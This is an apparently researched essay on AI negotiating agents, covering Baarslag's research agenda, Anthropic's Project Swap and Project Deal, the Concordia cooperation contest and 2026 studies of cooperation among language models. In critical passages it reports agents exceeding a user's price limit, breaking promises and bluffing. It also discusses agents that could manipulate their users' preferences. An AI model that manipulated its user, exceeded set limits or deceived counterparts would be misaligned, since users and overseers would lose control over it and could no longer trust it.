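Part of the increase probably comes from the comparison itself. Someone who is happy to share their location but not their contacts has to refuse a take-it-or-leave-it request for both, whereas negotiation lets them share the location alone. That is a real benefit, but more sharing is not good in itself, and the companies that collect the data gain from it too. People felt no worse about sharing more, but they might also say that if they did not know what happened to the data afterwards. A stricter test would compare negotiation with a rule that apps may not demand data they don't need.

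### What a five-minute conversation can tell an agent

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly how well an agent can represent its user. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee was then represented by an agent that traded on an open market. Participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its user's.

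The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, four or five more than it would have by guessing. Anthropic nevertheless calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. This supports the view Baarslag and colleagues put forward nine years earlier that representation is a central obstacle. But the test was friendly, since colleagues were swapping books they wanted to give away and all the agents were versions of Claude. Trading skill would matter more if an agent faced a company trying to exploit it.

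Anthropic also re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is consistent with *Project Deal*, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Instructions can still matter, as the results for friendlier agents in the MIT competition suggested. But a user with a weak model may not be able to compensate by writing better instructions.

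### Deals that repeat

A longer interview is more worthwhile if the agent will use the answers many times. Baarslag and colleagues therefore saw the clearest opportunities in repeated negotiations, such as neighbours trading energy. Repetition can also make better deals possible. Suppose two households share a battery. On Monday a full charge is worth 0.8 to the first household and 0.3 to the second, and on Tuesday the values are reversed. If they bargain separately each day and split the charge equally, each household gets 0.55 over the two days. If they bargain over both days together, the first can take all of Monday's charge and the second all of Tuesday's, and each gets 0.8.

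The second household has to trust that its turn will come, and neither can be sure on Monday what it will need on Tuesday. Payment would help, but it requires a price for each favour and may spoil an arrangement that relies on goodwill. A virtual currency needs a rule for households that run out of it. Baarslag and colleagues also suggest reputation scores, which they think need more research in this setting.

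Users' preferences change over months. For example, living within sight of wind turbines can alter people's views on different kinds of renewable energy. An agent that never asks about preferences again will keep pursuing goals its user has dropped.

Baarslag and colleagues also see an "opportunity" here that deserves more suspicion than they give it. An agent that understands how preferences change could steer its user towards ones that are easier to satisfy. In the job negotiation, it could persuade the candidate that a car doesn't matter instead of getting them one. The agent would then score well against the candidate's new preferences, so the problem would not show up in the usual measure of success.

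### Transparent to the user, unpredictable to the opponent

People want to understand an agent before they let it make important decisions for them. Baarslag and colleagues propose showing users the range of possible outcomes and letting them set principles for how the agent may behave. A guaranteed range, like the price bounds Uber gives for a ride, may be enough when little is at stake, but users need a measure of risk when the stakes are higher. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst cases.

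Such a measure can change which plan a user prefers. In the earlier example with a backup worth 0.5, offering A then C has a slightly higher expected utility than offering C then B. But in the worst 30% of cases, the first plan averages 0.50 and the second 0.54. A cautious user could reasonably choose the second, and wouldn't need to know how the agent found either plan to do so.

Baarslag and colleagues argue that being predictable to the opponent can be "disastrous". An employer who knows that the candidate's agent always gives in during the last minute will wait until then. The researchers therefore think an agent may act unpredictably, even to confuse the other side, as long as its user understands the consequences.

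This fits poorly with their hopes for repeated deals, because the household that gives up the battery on Monday needs to predict what the other agent will do on Tuesday. Baarslag and colleagues also write that the success of negotiating agents depends as much on the other side accepting them as on users doing so, and few people would welcome an opponent designed to confuse them. The conflict shrinks if an agent is unpredictable only about its next offer, where this is useful, and reliably keeps its agreements.

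Transparency towards the user is also incomplete, because users can't tell from a range of outcomes whether their agent bargained well. In two of *Project Deal*'s four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

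The users did not notice the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had both sets of results in front of them, which real customers would not.

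### Lying and responsibility

Baarslag and colleagues ask whether an agent should lie for its user and leave the question open. They say that lawyers may lie for their clients and that, to some extent, people expect them to, but this claim is too broad. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact, though claims about what a client would settle for don't normally count as such statements. By that standard, the candidate's agent could say that she would not work for less than €4,000 even if she would, but it could not invent a rival job offer.

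Even the permitted kind of bluff does harm if every agent uses it. The better contracts in the job negotiation depend on the employer finding out that the candidate cares more about the car than about hours. If agents say whatever helps their side, neither can believe the other, and each has to guess the other side's preferences from its offers. An agent can keep its user's reservation value secret without lying about it. But a user whose agent is the only honest one may lose out, so a ban on lying works best when it binds both sides.

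Baarslag and colleagues expect people to feel this temptation. They compare it to self-driving cars, and suggest that people may say agents should be ethical but give up the principle when it costs them money. People also tend to care less about fairness when another person negotiates for them. Some early research suggested that they behave more ethically when a computer negotiates for them, but Baarslag and colleagues thought the question needed far more study.

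They propose that users should answer for what an agent tries to achieve and for the principles it follows. This makes sense for limits that a user can state and check, such as a maximum price. It works less well when an agent ignores the limit, as the agent that overspent on an iPhone did. In that case, the company that built the agent seems more responsible than the buyer.

Users may also have less control over their own choices than the proposal assumes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. Anthropic randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts picked that option 86% of the time. If experts follow an agent this often in their own field, a user's approval of a negotiating agent's goals may be weak evidence of what the user would have chosen alone.

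Some harms do not come from any one user's decision. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that agents bargaining with each other will help set prices and conventions, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined result could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. If the agents of a hundred landlords each learn to hold out for slightly more rent, tenants pay more, even though each landlord gave an ordinary instruction to get a good price. Holding each landlord responsible for their own agent would not help the tenants, so a remedy would have to come from rules for the whole market.

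### Who benefits, and what Baarslag would delegate

Baarslag and colleagues hoped that negotiating agents would help people who dislike bargaining or do it badly. One example was women's greater reluctance to negotiate salaries, which they described as a major contributor to the gender pay gap. They also warned that agents could increase injustice if only wealthy people had them. In *Project Deal*, people with the weaker model did worse without knowing it, which makes that warning more concrete.

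Their economic case for replacing fixed prices with negotiation is less convincing. They write that negotiation moves markets closer to first-degree price discrimination, in which each customer pays the most they are willing to pay. More people can then buy, but if the discrimination is perfect, the seller keeps all the gain. Whether customers benefit depends on how well their agents bargain against the seller's. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that fixed prices treat everyone alike, and they call for regulation and ethical guidelines.

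In the CWI interview, Baarslag said that scientists often describe new technology too optimistically. He wanted the inventor of a negotiation algorithm to think about people who have no access to it, and about what happens when everyone uses it. His examples of AI's social effects included discrimination, job losses and fake news. He does not seem to have taken a public position on wider risks such as losing control of advanced AI.

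Baarslag would delegate some decisions more fully than others. He imagined a program negotiating a job offer on its own and coming back with a proposal. He thought a computer could help form a Dutch coalition government by searching for packages of policies that suit every party, but that it could be "no more than an advisor" on fundamental ethical questions. He applied his own research when he bought his first house, according to SG Groningen's *How Computers Can Help Us Negotiate*, the announcement of one of his talks.

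When CWI announced Baarslag's inaugural lecture of 17 September 2026, it claimed more broadly that mathematical models such as Pandora's rule and optimal stopping are an "essential link" in enabling AI to make understandable decisions on people's behalf. Pandora's rule makes some decisions easy to explain. An agent can tell its user that it asked about deal X because X might be worth 0.9, and the user can check the calculation. A language model can also give a reason for accepting $65 for a bicycle, but that reason may not describe how the model reached the decision.

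The mathematics therefore helps only if it determines the decision, as in Nguyen and colleagues' freight agent, whose prices came from a formula. The quality of the explanation also depends on the accuracy of the numbers used. An agent that misjudges 39% of its user's preferences between pairs of books can follow Pandora's rule perfectly and explain its choice clearly, but still choose the wrong book.

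## What the Concordia contest measured and found

In late 2024, a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how well agents built on language models cooperate with partners they have never met. It used Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source framework in which such agents act in a world described in text. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. A program called the game master, which also relies on a language model, then determines what happens, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game.

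These agents have no table of weights like the job candidate's. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced the framework, describes them as planning in ordinary language, with nothing resembling an explicit utility function.

The Cooperative AI Foundation organised the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and three universities. The foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page names 14 organisers and lists Baarslag separately, on a five-member advisory board. He also co-wrote the contest proposal. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) presents the results and lists Baarslag as one of 18 main authors. The appendix describes the contestants' work but not what each author did, so the paper's conclusions are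 not evidence of Baarslag's personal views.

### How the contest measured cooperation

Smith and colleagues start from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To define cooperative intelligence, they add a wide range of partners and count only goals that bring mutual gains. The contest page's definition is slightly more demanding, since an agent must achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An agent that agrees to a mutually beneficial deal but takes nearly all the benefit fits Smith and colleagues' definition better than the contest page's.

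The contest used five mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

| Setting | What the agents do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Each wants a better price |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Each has a favourite but wants company |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Those who keep working still earn wages |
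| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate a defence against raiders | Each village would like the other to contribute more |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Breaking a promise can pay |

Haggling is the scenario closest to the negotiations Baarslag studies. Two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over several rounds, and the scoring rewards deals that benefit both sides. If an apple cost the seller one coin and the buyer can resell it for three, any price in between leaves both better off, but every extra coin for the seller is one less for the buyer. The merchants have only a price to settle, so they can't trade one issue for another the way the candidate did with hours and the car. Cooperation here mostly means reaching a deal at all, without spoiling the relationship for later rounds.

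In one game, a merchant called Maeve said she had paid two coins each for some bruised apples and would therefore sell them for one and a half. The buyer offered one, Maeve came down to one and a quarter, and they made a deal. If she was telling the truth, she would have lost money at every price she named. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise such games, and it praised Maeve's mix of assertiveness and flexibility. It also credited another merchant, who failed to reach a deal, with "strong interpersonal skills", so summaries like these describe how an agent negotiates better than they describe its results.

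Each scenario combines a setting with background players, whose behaviour the organisers set. Some are naive altruists, some are stubborn and some cooperate only if others do. The agent under test, called the focal agent, fills most of the places in the group in a resident scenario and a minority of them in a visitor scenario. Suppose a strike succeeds if four out of five workers join. In a resident scenario with four copies of the focal agent and one strike-breaker, all four copies must keep striking to win, even though the fifth worker is still earning. In a visitor scenario where three of the four background players are already striking, the single focal agent has to notice that its choice decides the result.

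Two teams tried to take advantage of this arrangement. One built an agent that could detect its own copies, and the other built one that changed its strategy to suit the kind of scenario it seemed to be in. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26.

From September to November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. These varied the time, the place and the number of players but came from the same five settings. The contest therefore tested whether agents could handle new versions of familiar problems rather than completely new kinds of problem.

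Every agent ran on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations and prompt the model with a series of questions before each action. This stopped richer teams from winning by paying for a better model.

### Scores and the baseline

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the theoretical minimum for the scenario and 1 the theoretical maximum. The average rescaled score was 0.426. Agents did fairly poorly in most scenarios, but in several the average passed 0.5, and in one it came close to 0.9.

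An average of 0.426 may be better than it sounds, because even perfect cooperation often scores well below 1 if the maximum is the most that one agent could get. Merchants who split the gain from an apple equally would score 0.5 each. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate, 5 for cheating a cooperator and 0 for being cheated, two cooperators would score 0.6 each.

The contest also scored agents differently from the general method, in which an agent's score depends on how many members of the group cooperate. In the contest, a language model scored each agent on its own results, which would favour a seller who got 2.9 coins for the apple over one who accepted 2. The organisers designed the scenarios so that cooperating would usually benefit an agent, but the two measures can still differ.

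Comparing submissions with a simple baseline avoids part of this problem, since the baseline was scored the same way. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* report, 15 of the 25 submissions beat the strongest baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline.

They do not explain how the rational agent works. United Nations University, in its documentation for a later version of Concordia, describes an agent of that name as making utility-maximising, game-theoretic decisions. Since Concordia agents have no explicit utility function, the baseline was most likely an ordinary agent told to consider its options and choose the one that best served its goal. If so, most teams did not clearly improve on a short prompt after two months of work. ANAC's Diplomacy entrants had similar trouble beating a player that did not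 negotiate.

### The finalists

Smith and colleagues refer to five finalists in some places and six in others. Their ranking tables show six agents in the final, the top five submissions plus the rational agent.

| Agent | How it worked | Place in first round | Place in final | Elo rating in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looked for common ground among the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 4 | 1 | 1561 |
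| fluffyagent_v16 | Built a model of the situation and the other agents, then asked for advice based on game theory | 2 | 2 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | Gave each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the lowest expected loss | 5 | 3 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Considered each agent's state of mind and avoided risk | 3 | 4 | 1476 |
| rational_agent | Baseline | 16 | 5 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents | 1 | 6 | 1433 |

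Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a single number. In the first round, MegaMind led the rational agent by 111 points, which means winning about 65% of comparisons on the usual scale. In the final, where the top agents played each other, MegaMind fell behind the baseline. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, but all of them agreed on the top three.

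MegaMind's method of countering its opponents may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against other strong agents. The winner's place in the first round ranged from second to 13th depending on the ranking method. As in ANAC, an agent's rank depends a good deal on who else is playing.

Four of the five submissions in the final explicitly estimated what the other agents wanted or how they would behave, or weighed possible losses. It is hard to credit these designs for the agents' success, though, because other submissions with similar ideas did badly. Another agent with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th, one point below the baseline. An agent that combined the former hostage negotiator Chris Voss's techniques with a reputation system came 14th. The details of the code probably mattered as much as the idea behind it.

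The survey of contestants gives some support to this. Among the 20 teams that replied, those that rated their programming skills higher tended to rank better (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where 1 is best). Higher self-rated knowledge of game theory correlated weakly with a worse rank (+0.20). These are self-ratings from a small group, but they suggest that the ranking partly measured software engineering skill.

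### Why the agents scored low

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues say this may reflect overfitting, in which a design works on the examples used to tune it but not on new ones. The daily feedback made overfitting easy. But the final scenarios may also have been harder, because some included background players who offered no real opportunity to cooperate. The rational agent's scores could help distinguish these explanations, because nobody tuned that agent on the leaderboard. If its score fell as much as the others', the final scenarios were harder.

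Before the contest, the designers tagged the scenarios with the skills they expected agents to need. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario was tagged with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest measured the skills it was meant to.

The tags can't show that the skills caused the difficulty. In the published table of settings, convention following applies only to Reality Show and coordination only to Pub Coordination. With 14 scenarios, coordination may appear hard only because the pub scenarios were hard for some other reason, such as a maximum score that was nearly impossible to reach. A better test would change one thing at a time, for example by running the same pub scenario twice and telling the agent in one version where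 everyone else was going.

A second analysis estimated each agent's abilities and found that the best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion. It used only the tags associated with lower scores and covered only agents whose results it could predict fairly well. The finding is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that better persuasion would have improved the other agents.

Gemma 2 itself is another likely cause. It sometimes produced no meaningful output, and contestants often saw agents say one thing and do another. When a merchant justifies a price of one and a half coins by saying that she paid two, the problem may be arithmetic rather than cooperation. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and the contest can't show how much of the low average came from the model rather than the code around it. Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that the model can matter more than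 the instructions people give it.

### Cooperation among newer models

Frontier models now negotiate as well as MBA students, so they would probably avoid some of Gemma's mistakes. But better reasoning does not automatically make a model more cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies showed similar strategic skill, but their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. Four frontier Anthropic models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability. The Concordia scores could have been very different if the organisers had chosen another company's model of the same size.

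An agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, so a high cooperation rate is not enough to show cooperative intelligence. It is also a poor guide to how an agent bargains. In the same experiments, models that often cooperated did not ask for less when they had to divide something.

Concordia agents have a long-term memory, which can also affect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning first, when they could see different numbers of past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B, from the generation after the contest's model, cooperated almost every time, however many rounds it could see. Gemma's higher rate isn't necessarily better, because it doesn't show whether Gemma would stop cooperating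 with a partner who cheated.

A model's results also depend on its partner. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed two models at a time in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members pay into a common fund and may lose what they have left if the fund falls short. The results, apparently the percentage of groups that reached the target, were 99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Claude Haiku 4.5 but 9% for the same Gemini model with Qwen3-235B. When the chance of loss rose from 10% to 90%, the second pair's result rose only from 8% to 10%. These models seem to have had trouble adjusting to the stakes, although the game gave them a strong reason to.

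The 2026 test closest to negotiation is a board game. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had each of six models play against a copy of itself. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. Neither starts with chips of the other's colour, so they can promise to pay for each other's squares. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each remaining chip is worth 5. A player who starts with 16 chips and pays for the shortest route of six moves ends with 70 points.

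On 40 of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips. Suppose Red's solo route is worth 70. If Blue covers two of Red's squares and Red covers one of Blue's, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65 instead of 0. Red has to take a different route to benefit, because Blue can only cover blue squares. Without enforceable contracts, none of the six models found a deal that left both players better off on any of these boards. Red's 70 is in effect its reservation value, so a user represented by Red would have gained nothing or ended up worse off for helping Blue.

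The models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures were deliberate, and others happened because a player had run out of chips. When Wyse and colleagues let players agree on a contract that a program then enforced, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, Blue's score rose by 68% and Red's did not change significantly. The contracts prevented broken promises, but the stronger player still failed to use its better position.

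The form of the contract also affected how often players succeeded. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% with one in ordinary language, which a language model had to interpret at each turn. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. But agents with the ordinary-language version proposed half as many further trades, and when they refused one, they nearly always gave the contract as their reason.

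All six models date from 2025, and most played each board only once, so the exact percentages may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.
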